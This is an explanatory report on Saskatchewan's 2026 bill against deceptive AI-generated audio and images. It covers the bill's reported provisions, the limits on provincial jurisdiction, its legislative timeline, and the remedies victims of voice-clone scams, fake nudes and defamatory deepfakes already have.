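# Saskatchewan's 2026 bill on deceptive AI content

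## What has Saskatchewan introduced, and where does the bill stand?

On 17 November 2026, Tim McLeod, justice minister of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, introduced a bill in the provincial legislature against using artificial intelligence to deceive people. The government wants to hold people accountable when they use AI-made audio or images to mislead the public, and to give victims a way to get compensation and have the material removed.

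The fullest account of the bill's introduction is a Canadian Press story, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting use of fake AI content to deceive public* (Simes, 2026). McLeod told reporters that some people will misuse the technology, and that he wants "a framework that will hold them accountable" when they try to deceive or to target the vulnerable. Global News' *Bill targeting fake, deceptive AI content introduced in Saskatchewan* (2026) describes the target as the "deceptive and illegal use of AI". News reports summarise the bill and quote the minister but don't give its number, formal title or clauses, so an account based on them can describe the bill only in outline.

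The government had promised the bill three weeks earlier, on 27 October, in the speech from the throne, which opens each session of the legislature. The lieutenant governor, who represents the King in the province, reads the speech, but the government writes it and uses it to announce the laws it plans. According to paNOW's *Senior care, MAID and AI* (2026), the planned act would prohibit the misuse of AI-generated voices and images in the areas of elections, consumer transactions and privacy. The government called many uses of AI helpful but said that some people were using it for deceit and fraud.

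Premier Scott Moe, who leads the governing Saskatchewan Party, told reporters the same day that the promise was the second part of a conversation about AI. The first part was about where the technology is located and whose law governs it, an active issue in Saskatchewan, where Bell Canada is building a very large AI data centre outside Regina. The second was "what guidelines we can actually put on how AI is being used", including uses he called nefarious or criminal. He expected similar initiatives from the federal government in the following months and years.

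Reports of the tabling describe a general measure against deceptive content, which would also cover AI-made intimate images. They do not repeat the three fields from the throne speech, and they do not make clear whether the bill covers elections and consumer transactions in separate parts or under one broad rule.

### Deepfakes and voice clones

A deepfake is a realistic audio recording, image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice. To make one, a user gives the software a recording of that person, which can be as short as a few seconds. The software extracts the features that make the voice recognisable, such as its pitch, timbre and accent. It can then turn any sentence the user types into speech in that voice, even if the words are not in the recording, so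 someone can use a clone to hold a telephone conversation.

In Saskatchewan, Moe has complained of online deepfakes that used his likeness to promote cryptocurrency schemes. Rod McKendrick of the Saskatchewan Seniors Mechanism, a group that speaks for older people, joined the minister at the tabling and described scammers who phone grandparents, pretend to be their grandchildren and ask for money. Simes gives no figure for how many of these callers used a cloned voice. Scammers used this trick before voice cloning existed, relying on a bad phone line and the grandparent's fear. Cloning makes the trick more convincing and lets a caller pass for a specific grandchild.

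### What a province can legislate

Canada divides lawmaking between the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures, which limits what any province can do about deepfakes. Under the Constitution Act, 1867, only Parliament can make criminal law. The provinces have power over "property and civil rights", which courts have read broadly enough to include contracts, most lawsuits between private people, consumer protection and much of privacy law. Each province, including Saskatchewan, also makes the rules for elections to its own legislature. Parliament makes the rules for federal elections, and in June 2026 it acted against political deepfakes through the Strong and Free Elections Act, as Nichols reported in *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures* (2026).

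All three fields in the throne speech therefore fall under provincial jurisdiction, and the government probably chose them with that in mind.

The 1867 Act also allows a province to impose fines, and even imprisonment, to enforce its own valid laws, so a penalty alone does not make a provincial law criminal. Courts look at the law's dominant purpose and effect, which Canadian lawyers call its "pith and substance". In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Nova Scotia legislation that barred abortions outside hospitals on pain of heavy fines. The judges concluded that the province was trying to suppress a practice it considered wrong, which is a matter for criminal law. In 2009 the same court upheld an Ontario law that attached a civil consequence to crime without creating a new crime. It let the province take the proceeds of crime through a civil court. The case concerned cash that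 police had found in a man's car, although nobody had charged him with a crime connected with the money.

The Ontario case is the more encouraging one for Saskatchewan. Much of what Moe meant by criminal purposes, especially fraud, is already an offence under the federal Criminal Code. Saskatchewan cannot add to the Code or raise its penalties, but it can let fraud victims sue and get court orders against the material, and it can fine people who break a provincial rule.

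A hypothetical case shows how these routes differ. A caller clones a young man's voice, calls his grandmother and tricks her out of $5,000. Fraud is a crime, so police can investigate and a prosecutor can take the case to criminal court, where the prosecutor must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Conviction brings a criminal record and possibly prison. The grandmother is a witness and does not decide whether the case goes ahead.

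She does decide whether to bring a civil claim, which is a lawsuit by the person harmed. She must find the caller, name him as the defendant and pay for the suit, at least at first. But she has less to prove, because the judge need only think her account more likely true than not. If she wins, the court finds the caller liable rather than guilty. It can order him to pay her and, in some cases, to do something or stop doing it.

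A provincial offence is a breach of provincial law that the state prosecutes, such as speeding. The usual penalty is a fine, which goes to the government rather than the victim, and the offender is not convicted under the Criminal Code. For many provincial offences, the prosecutor has to prove only that the accused committed the prohibited act. The accused can then avoid conviction by showing that they took reasonable care.

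Coverage of the Saskatchewan bill mixes the language of prosecutions and civil claims. Simes writes that creators "found guilty", a term from prosecutions, would compensate the victim, as in a civil claim. McLeod added that enforcement would be up to the police, who ordinarily have no part in a private lawsuit. His remark makes most sense if the bill creates provincial offences alongside the right to sue, or if he was thinking of conduct that is already criminal, but the press reports do not make clear which.

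### From first reading to a law in force

Saskatchewan's legislature has a single chamber, the Legislative Assembly, where a bill must pass three readings. At first reading, the minister formally introduces the bill and members agree, without debate, to receive it. At second reading, the minister explains the bill's purpose and members debate its principle. This debate rarely finishes in one day, so a member adjourns it and the Assembly resumes it at later sittings, sometimes for weeks. A committee then reviews the bill clause by clause, questions the minister and officials, and may amend it. Third reading is the final vote.

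The lieutenant governor then gives royal assent, the formal approval that turns a passed bill into an Act. An Act does not always take effect that day. It may set a later date or leave the date to cabinet, often because the government still has to write regulations or set up whatever the law needs to work. For example, early in 2026 the Assembly passed a law allowing forced drug treatment for people with addictions. Simes (2026) reported in *Saskatchewan legislature to resume with throne speech, debates over affordability* that it will not take effect until 2027.

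The 2025–26 session shows how long a bill can take to pass. The session opened with a throne speech on 22 October 2025 (Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan, 2025). Its closest match to the deepfake bill is Bill 31, the Defamation Act, which also deals with harmful online material and court orders to remove it. The Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan's *Debates and Proceedings (Hansard)* (2025) records that Bill 31 was introduced on 4 November 2025 and came up for second reading the next day. On 26 November, three weeks later, it was still at second reading, on the Assembly's list of adjourned debates with more than a dozen other bills.

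The spring sitting closed on 14 May 2026, according to the Government of Saskatchewan's *Spring sitting advances government's protection plan* (2026). The Defamation Act must have passed by about then, since members did not return for regular business until late October. It took effect on 1 October 2026, according to paNOW's *Saskatchewan updates defamation laws to reflect the digital age* (2026). That was almost eleven months after it was introduced.

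Some bills moved much faster. Bill 25, which amended the province's income tax law, went to committee with the next three numbered bills on 17 November 2025, according to that day's Hansard. It was one of five bills from the 2025 throne speech that had received royal assent by the time the government published its summary, *Measures Introduced to Keep Saskatchewan Strong, Safe and Secure During Fall Session*. But those bills had started early, and Bill 25 was already in second-reading debate on 4 November, when the Defamation Act was introduced.

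The deepfake bill reached the Assembly on 17 November, about two weeks later in the year than the Defamation Act did. The Building Schools Faster Act may be a better guide to the bill's first weeks. It was before the Assembly on the same date in 2025, and members were still debating it at second reading nine days later. The government can speed up a bill's passage, though nothing in the coverage suggests that McLeod has asked for this. If his bill keeps the pace of the Defamation Act, it will come into force around October 2027. That estimate is based on a single case, and the commencement date may depend more on cabinet than on the Assembly. The next provincial general election is due in 2028, so any rules on election deepfakes could be in force by then even if the bill passes slowly.

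### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

Introduction is the last stage that has been publicly reported. *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* (Kervin, 2026), published two days after the bill was tabled, still describes it as a new proposal and repeats the province's description of it as the first framework of its kind in Canada. No reports of a second-reading vote, a committee hearing or royal assent had been found by early December. Second-reading debate may well have begun, since it can start the day after introduction and newspapers seldom cover it. On 17 November, McLeod spoke of what people could do if the bill passes.

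The bill will very probably pass, because the government can carry it without opposition votes. The governing Saskatchewan Party won 34 of the 61 seats in the October 2024 general election, and the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP) won the other 27. The majority has held in this session. On 5 November 2026, the Assembly approved the throne speech by 32 votes to 21, and an NDP amendment declaring a loss of confidence in the government failed by the same margin (Cairns, 2026, *Throne speech passes as Bell AI, seniors' care dominate debate*).

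The bill could still die if the government delays it too long. When the lieutenant governor prorogues the legislature, ending the session on the government's advice, every bill that has not passed dies and its sponsor has to start again. Cairns (2026) reported in *NDP reintroduce bills that died during the previous session* that the NDP introduced six bills on 2 November based on ones it had lost when the previous session ended. Those were private members' bills, which a majority can leave to die without voting them down. A government bill that featured in the throne speech is in a far stronger position, and McLeod probably has until the autumn of 2027, when the next session would normally open.

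No NDP response to the deepfake bill has surfaced. The party's leader, Carla Beck, criticised the throne speech as a whole three weeks before the bill became public. Cairns (2026), in *Beck, NDP unimpressed by Speech from the Throne*, reported her view that the speech did not meet the moment. When the NDP pressed the government on AI in early November, it focused on the secrecy of the agreement behind the Bell data centre and the project's possible effect on power bills.

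Brittney Senger is the NDP's critic for technology, innovation and AI. Her Bill 636, one of the six bills of 2 November, would amend the province's consumer protection law to ban what its title calls "Unfair A.I. Pricing". The NDP is therefore willing to regulate some uses of AI through provincial law, but neither Senger nor Beck appears to have said whether the party will support McLeod's bill, try to amend it or vote against it.

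## What would the bill require, forbid and allow?

Most of what is publicly known about the bill's provisions comes from Simes's reporting for the Canadian Press, which paraphrases them and gives McLeod's answers to journalists. Searches up to early December 2026 did not find the bill's text, its explanatory notes, the government's 17 November news release or that day's Hansard. HR Insider's *Month In Review*, a digest of legal changes for employers, calls it Bill 76. No other source confirms the number, but it is consistent with the digest's dates for Bill 73 (9 November) and Bill 74 (10 November).

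A made-up case helps show what each provision would do. A video on social media shows the owner of a Saskatoon hardware store recommending an investment fund that pays 4 per cent a month. She never recommended it. A promoter used AI to make the video from her store's advertisements and did not mark it as AI-made. A retired customer recognises her, trusts her and sends the promoter $20,000.

### What counts as deceptive AI content

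The bill covers deceptive audio or visual content, according to Simes, and HR Insider lists images, videos and audio recordings. It would clearly cover the hardware-store video. Neither source mentions text, so the bill probably would not cover an email that AI wrote in the owner's name, although such an email could cheat the customer just as well. It is less clear whether the bill covers live phone calls. A call that uses a voice clone may not be recorded, but McKendrick, who spoke for seniors at the tabling, presented the bill as helping people who receive scam calls.

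The bill's effect would depend largely on its definitions. Alberta added a definition of "deepfake" to its election finance law in April 2026. According to Elections Alberta's *Election Finances and Contributions Disclosure Act Summary of Changes* (2026), it covers depictions in video, audio, photographic and other forms. Saskatchewan's drafters also had to decide whether the content must show a real, identifiable person, and how large a part AI must have played in making it. If the promoter had used ordinary editing software to cut together genuine clips of the owner so that she seemed to praise the fund, viewers would be just as misled, but a law limited to AI content might not apply.

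The reports don't give a legal test for deception either. Simes refers to "manipulative" and "deceptive" content. Global News and HR Insider both use the phrase "deceptive and illegal use of AI", so it probably comes from the government's announcement.

The most important gap concerns the mental element, meaning what a person must have intended, known or suspected to be held responsible. The promoter intends to deceive, because his scheme works only if viewers believe the video. A freelance editor he paid to make it may not share that aim but knows that viewers will think it is real. Someone who suspects the video is fake and reposts it anyway is reckless. The administrator of a neighbourhood group who shares it in good faith is careless at most. A law that requires intent would cover the promoter but might not cover the others. If recklessness were enough, and the law covered sharing as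 well as making, only the administrator would avoid liability.

McLeod spoke of people who are "attempting to deceive or target vulnerable individuals". This suggests that the bill would require intent, though he was explaining its purpose and may not have been following its wording. The federal ban on deepfakes of political figures requires an intent to mislead, as Nichols reported. If Saskatchewan took the same approach, a plaintiff would have to prove that the maker intended to mislead. Courts usually infer intent from what a person did, and the promoter's request for money would make that easy. It would be much harder if the maker of a realistic fake had asked for nothing and now called it a joke.

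### Who could sue, and for how much

The bill probably gives a claim both to people deceived by a deepfake and to people depicted in one, but no source states this. Simes writes that people who have "fallen prey to deepfakes" could take legal action against the creators. That phrase fits the customer, who lost money because he believed the video, better than the store owner, who wasn't deceived but whose name was damaged when the promoter used her face. McKendrick had deceived people in mind when he called the bill "another tool" for those who get scam calls, but McLeod said it would also apply to intimate images, where the person harmed is the one in the picture.

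The reports name only creators as defendants. This leaves unclear who counts as the creator when a promoter writes the script, a freelancer operates the software and a third person runs the account that posts the result. The federal ban avoids part of this problem because it applies to anyone who creates or distributes a forbidden imitation.

The coverage mentions no duties for the platform that carried the video or the company whose AI produced it. A short news story can leave things out, but a new provincial duty on large technology companies would have been the most newsworthy part of the bill, so the bill probably doesn't contain one. A federal bill, the Safe Social Media Act, would require social media services to assess and reduce the risks from seven kinds of harmful content, according to *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), a summary by the Canadian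 law firm Fasken. It also includes a requirement on labelling AI-generated content. Investment fraud is not one of the seven kinds, so of these two requirements, only the one on labelling would be relevant to the hardware-store video.

The court would decide how much compensation the creator pays. The customer would ask for the $20,000 he lost. The store owner would have to show that customers stayed away because of the video, or persuade a judge to compensate her for embarrassment. Some laws don't require proof of loss. Under the federal Copyright Act, for example, a copyright owner can choose to have the court award between $500 and $20,000 for each work infringed for commercial purposes, without proving any loss. The reports don't show whether Saskatchewan's bill has a minimum, a maximum or any award of this kind. Without an award that requires no proof of loss, many people who were embarrassed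 by a deepfake but lost little money would spend more on a lawsuit than they could recover.

The burden of proof is also unreported. Under the ordinary rule for civil claims, the plaintiffs would presumably have to show that the video was AI-made, that it was deceptive and that the defendant created it. The store owner can testify that she never recorded the endorsement, and the promoter would struggle to contradict her. Proving that he created the video would probably be harder, since he could have used another name.

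### Orders to destroy and remove content

Simes reports that a court could order creators to destroy the content and remove it from platforms. In the example, the promoter would have to delete his files and take down his posts. It is unclear whether he would also have to delete any voice model built from the owner's advertisements. If he kept the model, he could quickly make a new video.

As Simes describes it, this order is addressed to the creator. It would not by itself require anyone else to act, so copies on other people's accounts could stay up. The story's opening summary refers more broadly to courts ordering "the removal of manipulative AI content" without specifying who must remove it, so that wording could also cover a takedown order against the platform.

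The drafters had a model for broader powers in Saskatchewan's Defamation Act. It lets courts issue takedown and de-indexing orders when harmful online content keeps circulating after it is first published, according to paNOW. A de-indexing order requires a search engine to stop listing a page, so it binds a company that did not create the content. No report of the AI bill mentions de-indexing.

A lawsuit can take more than a year to reach judgment, while a fraudulent advertisement may reach most of its victims within days. The store owner would therefore want an interim order, which a judge grants before trial on a first look at the evidence. Courts can already make such orders, but the usual tests are demanding. A statute can relax them, but nobody has reported whether this bill does, when it would take effect, or whether it would cover videos that were posted before then and are still online.

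### The duty to mark AI content

Creators would have to clearly mark AI content that "could reasonably be believed as authentic", in Simes's paraphrase. Kervin says only that this duty applies "in certain circumstances". The promoter's video would need a mark, and without one he would be in breach even if nobody had sent him money.

This may be the widest provision in the bill, because the reported test depends on how the content appears, not on what its maker intended. If the store owner used AI to make a video of herself announcing a genuine sale, she would have to mark it, even though she agreed to it and every word was true, because viewers could easily think that someone had filmed her. On the same test, an estate agent would have to mark a photograph of an empty living room that AI had filled with furniture, and a farm magazine would have to mark an AI picture of a wheat field with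 no person in it. The bill may well exempt such cases, and Kervin's phrase "certain circumstances" would allow for that.

The reports do not describe what a clear marking looks or sounds like. On a video, it could be a caption that stays up throughout. A voice recording would need a spoken notice, which a caller impersonating a relative will not give. It is also unclear whether the duty begins when someone makes the content or only when they publish it, and who is responsible if a later user crops out the mark.

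The consequence of leaving out the mark is also unspecified. The province could fine the creator for the omission alone, or it could treat a missing mark as evidence of deception, which would help the victim's lawsuit. A mark might also protect the creator. If the promoter had shown "AI-generated" in pale grey letters during the last second of the video, he would argue that he had told viewers the truth. If marking were a complete defence, the case would depend on whether those letters were clear enough. If it were a separate duty, he could satisfy it and still owe the customer $20,000 for deceiving him.

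### Intimate images

McLeod said the legislation would also apply to AI-generated intimate images. A nude picture of a real woman that is clearly marked as AI-generated doesn't mislead anyone about its origin, but it still humiliates her. If the bill forbade only deceptive content, the maker could avoid the ban by adding the mark that the bill itself requires. McLeod is unlikely to want that, so the bill probably has a separate rule for intimate images, most likely one based on consent. It might instead cover only images that pass for real, which would leave a large gap.

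That gap would matter less in Saskatchewan than elsewhere. The province changed its rules on intimate images in 2021 to include those "altered in any way, made by any means", according to Biometric Update's *Alberta crafts laws to crack down on deepfake misinformation exploitation*. The coverage does not show whether the new bill would extend those rules, replace them or run alongside them.

A rule that depends on consent must specify who has to prove whether it was given. It is difficult to prove that consent was never given, and a victim who has to do so may face questions about her private life. Nova Scotia's government introduced a bill in September 2026 to remove this burden. The province's justice minister, Scott Armstrong, said victims would not have to prove that intimate images were shared without their consent (Fitzpatrick, 2026, *Nova Scotia to expand protections for people affected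 by AI-generated intimate images*). No one has reported McLeod's position on who should have to prove consent.

### Parody, satire and other uses

Simes writes that the bill does not limit the use of AI for other content, including parody and satire, "as long as it's not manipulative". McLeod said people could still express themselves freely with the technology. He expected uses that are "all meant in good fun" to continue, provided they do not amount to "defamation or deception". Under the province's new Act, defamation covers written and spoken statements that harm a person's reputation (Davidson, 2025, *Saskatchewan introduces legislation to modernize defamation laws*).

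Read literally, the bill's exception for parody gives satirists very little, because it covers only parody that does not deceive, which already falls outside the main prohibition. The federal ban on political deepfakes protects satirists more, because it has a defence for imitations intended as parody or satire. That defence can apply even when some viewers mistake a clip for the real thing.

A comedian might make an AI clip in which the store owner urges viewers to put their savings into gopher futures. Most people laugh, but then someone reposts ten seconds of it without the punchline, and a few viewers ask her how to invest. Under a defence like the federal one, the case would depend on the comedian's purpose. If the test in Saskatchewan's bill is only whether content misleads people, the fact that those few viewers were misled would count against him. McLeod's phrase "meant in good fun"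 suggests that purpose matters, but his condition about deception could refer to either purpose or effect.

If the duty to mark content depends only on whether the content looks authentic, a comedian would have to mark a realistic parody even when no one could sue over it.

### "Found guilty", and the role of the police

Simes writes that creators "found guilty" would compensate the victim. He probably means found liable in a lawsuit, since the rest of his description suggests a civil claim. But he could mean convicted of an offence, because a judge who convicts someone of fraud under the Criminal Code can also order the offender to repay the victim, and a province can allow similar orders for provincial offences.

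McLeod's statement that policing agencies would enforce the law is harder to attribute to loose wording. Police might arrest a creator for contempt if he defied a court order in a lawsuit, but "enforce" would be an odd word for such a small role. The throne speech also promised an act "prohibiting" certain misuse, and the phrase "illegal use" in later coverage suggests a ban that the state can punish. The bill therefore probably creates at least one provincial offence alongside the civil claim, perhaps for deceptive use, for failing to mark content, or for both. The bill's text could still show otherwise, and no source mentions a fine.

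Fraud is already a crime, so McKendrick exaggerated when he told reporters that the authorities can do nothing about scam calls "because there is no legislation". But the promoter could be much easier to convict of a marking offence than of fraud. To convict him of fraud, a prosecutor must prove that he acted dishonestly and knew that he was putting someone's money at risk. Under a 1978 Supreme Court of Canada ruling, the prosecutor would not have to prove intent for a marking offence unless the bill uses words such as "wilfully" or "knowingly". It could be enough that the promoter made a realistic AI video and did not mark it, and he could hardly argue that he had taken reasonable care. The same rule would apply to the store owner with her unmarked sale video, and she might not know about it.

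### Are elections and consumer transactions covered?

Of the three fields in the throne speech, the bill clearly covers privacy, since HR Insider lists privacy protections for victims among its contents and McLeod extended it to intimate images.

The phrase "consumer transactions" does not appear in the coverage, but scams dominated the presentation, and the government said that deepfakes cause financial hardship. A general rule against deceptive content would cover the hardware-store video, but a rule limited to consumer transactions might not, because that term usually refers to buying goods or services for personal use, and the province regulates investments under separate securities law.

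The main uncertainty is how the bill would apply to elections. In Simes's story, fake content of politicians comes up only in connection with Alberta's law and with cryptocurrency advertisements that used Moe's likeness to scam people out of their savings. A general rule could still apply during a campaign. Suppose the store owner is running for the legislature, and an AI video shows her promising to close the local hospital. The video is deceptive and unmarked, so its maker would have broken the rules under the reported tests. But voters who changed their minds because of it have lost no money and have little to claim. The candidate could sue, but a judgment in her favour would probably come long after election day. To protect an election, the bill would need a faster procedure and probably a role for the province's chief electoral officer, but no report mentions either.

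## What could a victim in Saskatchewan already do without the bill?

Taking a woman's money by pretending to be her grandson has been a crime for as long as Canada has had a Criminal Code. Rod McKendrick was therefore wrong about the law when, according to Simes, he claimed that the authorities can do nothing about scam calls because no legislation covers them.

He would have been much closer to the truth if he had been talking about AI-made intimate images. The federal offence of sharing intimate images did not cover them until July 2026, four months before he spoke.

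What a victim can already do depends on what the fake shows and what harm it causes. The options differ for the grandmother who lost $5,000 to a caller who cloned her grandson's voice, a university student whose classmate circulates a fake nude of her, and a teacher shown making a racist remark in a fake video.

### The grandmother and the cloned voice

The caller has committed fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison if the sum is $5,000 or less and 14 years if it is more. He has probably also committed identity fraud, which means fraudulently impersonating another person to gain an advantage, obtain property or put someone at a disadvantage. To prove identity fraud, a prosecutor would have to show that he posed as the grandson and why. The grandmother's evidence about the call would help considerably in proving both.

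The Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), which began as Bill C-16, allows courts to accept affidavits (sworn written statements) in certain cases of identity theft and identity fraud. So the grandson might be able to confirm in writing that he never made the call, without appearing in court.

The grandmother can also sue for deceit, a civil claim that judges developed long before computers. The Supreme Court of Canada restated its four elements in 2014. She must show that the defendant made a false statement, that he knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, that the statement caused her to act, and that she lost something as a result. All four are present here. She could claim her $5,000 and possibly punitive damages, and the sum is small enough for small claims court, where people often appear without a lawyer.

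Her grandson may have his own claim under Saskatchewan's Privacy Act, which makes it a civil wrong to violate someone's privacy "wilfully and without claim of right". One example in the Act, which the province's Court of King's Bench quoted in Robertson (2025), is using a person's name, likeness or voice without consent to advertise something or for any other gain. The person must be identifiable, and the user must have intended to exploit the name, likeness or voice. The grandson would not have to prove that he lost anything.

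The Government of Saskatchewan's *The Privacy Act* (1978) dates this provision to 1973–74, so the drafters can't have had voice clones in mind. A defendant could argue that he used an imitation of the voice, not the voice itself. The stronger reply is that he built the clone from a recording of the grandson and chose it because the grandmother would recognise it. No reported Saskatchewan ruling on this point has surfaced. Either way, the provision protects the grandson but not the grandmother, because the caller didn't use her name, face or voice.

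The province's consumer protection law doesn't help her either. It is aimed at suppliers who mislead their customers about goods or services, and a caller who begs for bail money isn't selling anything. The law would be more useful to someone who bought a worthless joint remedy from a real company because an AI clone of a doctor recommended it.

So the grandmother can report two crimes and has a good civil claim. But she doesn't know the caller's name, and another right to sue him would not help her identify him. McKendrick may have meant that the police seldom make progress in these cases. If so, the complaint is about enforcement, which a new statute would only partly address.

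### The student and the fake nude

The law on fake nudes has changed more than any other in this area. The old federal offence covered a "visual recording" of a person who was nude or engaged in sexual activity. In *MSK*, a 2026 case, Nova Scotia judge Bronwyn Duffy held that AI-generated nudes were not recordings because no camera had captured them, and she called on Parliament to revise the law. *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes*, Marck's August 2026 analysis, describes that ruling and one from Ontario that also limited the offence to genuine recordings of a person's body. The Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act*, a comparison of the law before and after the reform, also states that the old offence did not apply to sexual deepfakes.

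Bill C-16 closed that gap. The government introduced it on 9 December 2025, the House of Commons passed it by 192 votes to 133 on 11 June 2026, and it received royal assent a week later, according to the Parliament of Canada's official status page, *C-16*. Marck notes that the new definition took effect on 18 July. It cannot be used to convict someone for sharing a fake before that date, because the Charter bars convicting people of acts that were not crimes at the time.

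An intimate image now includes a visual representation made by electronic or mechanical means, "including by means of artificial intelligence software". The representation must show an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. Members of Parliament added the phrase about AI in committee, as the markings in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-16* (2026) show. The government's original wording would already have covered AI images, so the addition mainly prevents argument about whether they count.

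To convict the classmate, a prosecutor would have to prove that he knowingly shared the picture, and that he either knew the student did not consent or was reckless about whether the student consented. The maximum sentence is now 10 years, up from five. Threatening to share such a picture is a separate offence with the same maximum. The court can also restrict an offender's use of the internet.

The offence covers only sharing and threatening to share, so a classmate who makes the picture and keeps it to himself does not commit it. (If the student were under 18, the much stricter law on child sexual abuse material could apply, and that law also forbids making it.) The picture must also be "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person". A classmate who stamps "AI-generated" across the student's body in large letters could argue that the picture fails this test, although a prosecutor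 could reply that other people would crop the words out.

The National Association of Women and the Law, an advocacy group, objected to this test in its brief on the bill. It argued that the harm comes from exploiting a person's image to make sexual material, whether or not anyone believes the result is real. According to Marck, its objection extends to pictures that place a real person in an impossible scene, such as outer space. The group would have required only that the person's body look reasonably convincing.

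If the student wants money or a removal order, she can use a separate part of Saskatchewan's Privacy Act. That part came into force on 15 September 2018 and let victims sue anyone who distributed their intimate images without consent (Kilpatrick, *Saskatchewan’s New Revenge Porn Law*, 2018). In November 2021 the government introduced amendments to cover digitally altered copies and threats to distribute (paNOW, *Amendments made to revenge porn legislation in Sask*, 2021). The amendments became law in 2022.

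*Online Harms*, a guide from Cybertip.ca, Canada's tip line for reporting the online sexual exploitation of children, explains the amended law. The defendant must have distributed the image or threatened to, knowing that the person shown did not consent or being reckless about whether she did. The court presumes that she did not consent, and the defendant has to show that he had reasonable grounds to believe she did. She does not have to prove any loss. Sharing an image in the public interest, for example with the police, is a defence.

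The remedies go further than anything reported about the new bill. A court can award damages, give the victim the defendant's profits, and order him to destroy his copies and make every reasonable effort to have the image removed from platforms and search results. It can also directly order the companies that run the platforms and search engines to remove it. This matters to the student because her classmate can't delete copies from other people's accounts.

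A victim who sues can win a large award. In *S.B. v D.H. 2022 SKKB 216*, as summarised by Canadian Media Lawyers, the Court of King's Bench awarded $160,000 plus costs over intimate videos and images. The judge decided the case without a full trial and rejected the argument that the victim was partly to blame. The recordings were apparently genuine, and a judge might award less for a fake, but there is no obvious reason the award would be trivial.

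There are two legal doubts about whether the Act covers the student's picture. The first comes from the Act's wording, which applies whether or not an image "has been altered in any way". If the classmate ran her holiday photograph through an app that removes clothing, he altered an image. But if he used software trained on her face to generate a new picture from a typed description, there may be no original to alter. Marck, drawing on work by the legal scholar Suzie Dunn, considers it unclear whether the wording covers a wholly generated image. British Columbia's government interprets the same phrase in its own law as covering AI-generated pictures, but its guidance doesn't bind judges in either province.

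The other doubt is whether the image meets the law's privacy condition. According to Cybertip.ca, it must have been recorded in circumstances that gave rise to a reasonable expectation of privacy. The student had no such expectation about a holiday photograph on her public page, and nobody recorded the nude scene. Her lawyer would argue that the legislature cannot have meant to exclude most altered images when it extended the law to cover them, and a judge would probably agree. The federal definition avoids this argument because its part on AI images has no privacy condition.

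Going to court is also a burden. Canadian Lawyer's *Intimate Images Protection Act*, a guide to the provincial laws, lists three provinces where a victim can apply for removal separately from a full claim for damages, and Saskatchewan isn't one of them. When the government introduced the 2021 amendments, an advocate named Kilback told Global News that the court process is often traumatising itself. Kilback preferred CyberScan, a Nova Scotia service whose staff contact the abuser on the victim's behalf and help get the images taken down.

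### The teacher and the racist remark

The teacher's best option is to sue for defamation, which may serve her better than the new bill. Under the general law, she has to show that the video would lower her in the eyes of a reasonable person, that it referred to her, and that at least one other person saw it. The court then presumes that the accusation is false, so a defendant who wants to rely on truth has to prove that she made the remark.

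She therefore doesn't need an expert to testify that AI made the video. She also doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to deceive anyone, and she can sue people who reposted the video as well as its creator. Under the new bill, a plaintiff would presumably have to prove that the content was AI-made and deceptive, and the press reports mention only creators as defendants.

A fake video can defame a victim even if it shows her saying things she never said instead of making a statement about her. Courts have long applied defamation law to films as well as to written and spoken statements. In 1934 an English court upheld a Russian princess's libel award over a film about Rasputin.

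The Defamation Act, which passed third reading on 14 April 2026 and took effect on 1 October, helps a victim. Under the older law, a plaintiff usually had to prove a financial loss for slander, which is spoken defamation, but not for libel, which is broadly defamation in lasting form. The parties could have spent time and money arguing over whether a fake audio clip was libel or slander. When introducing the bill for second reading, McLeod told the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan that the distinction had created arbitrary differences and that the new Act would replace both with a single action.

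Under the Act, courts can also order internet intermediaries, such as platforms and search engines, to take down or de-index content. In the same speech, McLeod said the reason was that a publication may remain in many places after the original is gone. A teacher may care more about de-indexing than damages if the video comes up every time a school board searches their name.

Another change could work against her. The Act treats a publication and its later republication by the same publisher as one event, so the time limit for suing does not restart when he reposts the video. If she doesn't sue over the first post and he reposts it years later, she may be too late to sue him. This rule would not cover a repost by someone else, because that person is a different publisher.

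The main weakness of existing remedies is that they are slow. Canadian judges are reluctant to restrain speech before trial in defamation cases because a defence might later succeed. They are more likely to grant an early order against an obvious fake, but the teacher could still lose her job in the week the video spreads. It is unclear from McLeod's speech and the coverage of the Act whether the Act makes early orders easier to get.

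The Privacy Act offers her less. Its rule on exploiting a likeness requires gain, and a former pupil who posts the video out of spite may gain nothing. That leaves the general claim for violation of privacy, which has often failed in Saskatchewan. A college instructor sued in May 2020, objecting that officials of his faculty association had passed around a letter of reprimand. Robertson dismissed his claim, with costs, in November 2025. In the ruling, Robertson also described earlier failed claims, including those by a hospital patient, a pupil whose teacher took his phone, and an employee whose employer had contacted an insurer.

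The hardware-store owner whose face a promoter used to sell an investment fund has a much stronger case under the same Act. He used her likeness to advertise and plainly meant to exploit it, and viewers could identify her. As printed in 2012, the Act lets a court award damages, forbid further use and make the defendant hand over his profits, and it gives her two years from discovering the violation to sue. She could probably sue for defamation as well, since the video makes her look as if she took part in a swindle.

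Another Saskatchewan statute, the Cyberstalking and Coercive Control Act, might apply if the video were part of a campaign. Judging by its title, the Act is aimed at people who pursue or try to control someone, such as a former partner who keeps sending new fakes to the teacher's employer. It would probably not cover a pupil who posts one video.

The teacher could go to the police, but they would usually tell her to see a lawyer. The Criminal Code makes it an offence to publish a defamatory libel that one knows to be false, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that offence in 1998 in a case from Saskatchewan. Prosecutors seldom use it. A charge of identity fraud is also arguable, because that offence covers impersonating someone in order to put them at a disadvantage.

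### What the bill would add

The bill's right to compensation would mostly duplicate rights these victims already have. The grandmother can sue for deceit, the student under the Privacy Act, and the teacher for defamation. The reported power to make creators destroy and remove content would also add little for the student or the teacher. If it binds only creators, it is weaker than the orders against platforms that both can already seek, and their lawyers would keep using the older statutes. It would be almost useless to the grandmother, because a telephone call leaves nothing online to remove.

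The bill could help the student more by settling the doubts about wholly generated images and the expectation of privacy. Adding a few words to the Privacy Act would also settle them.

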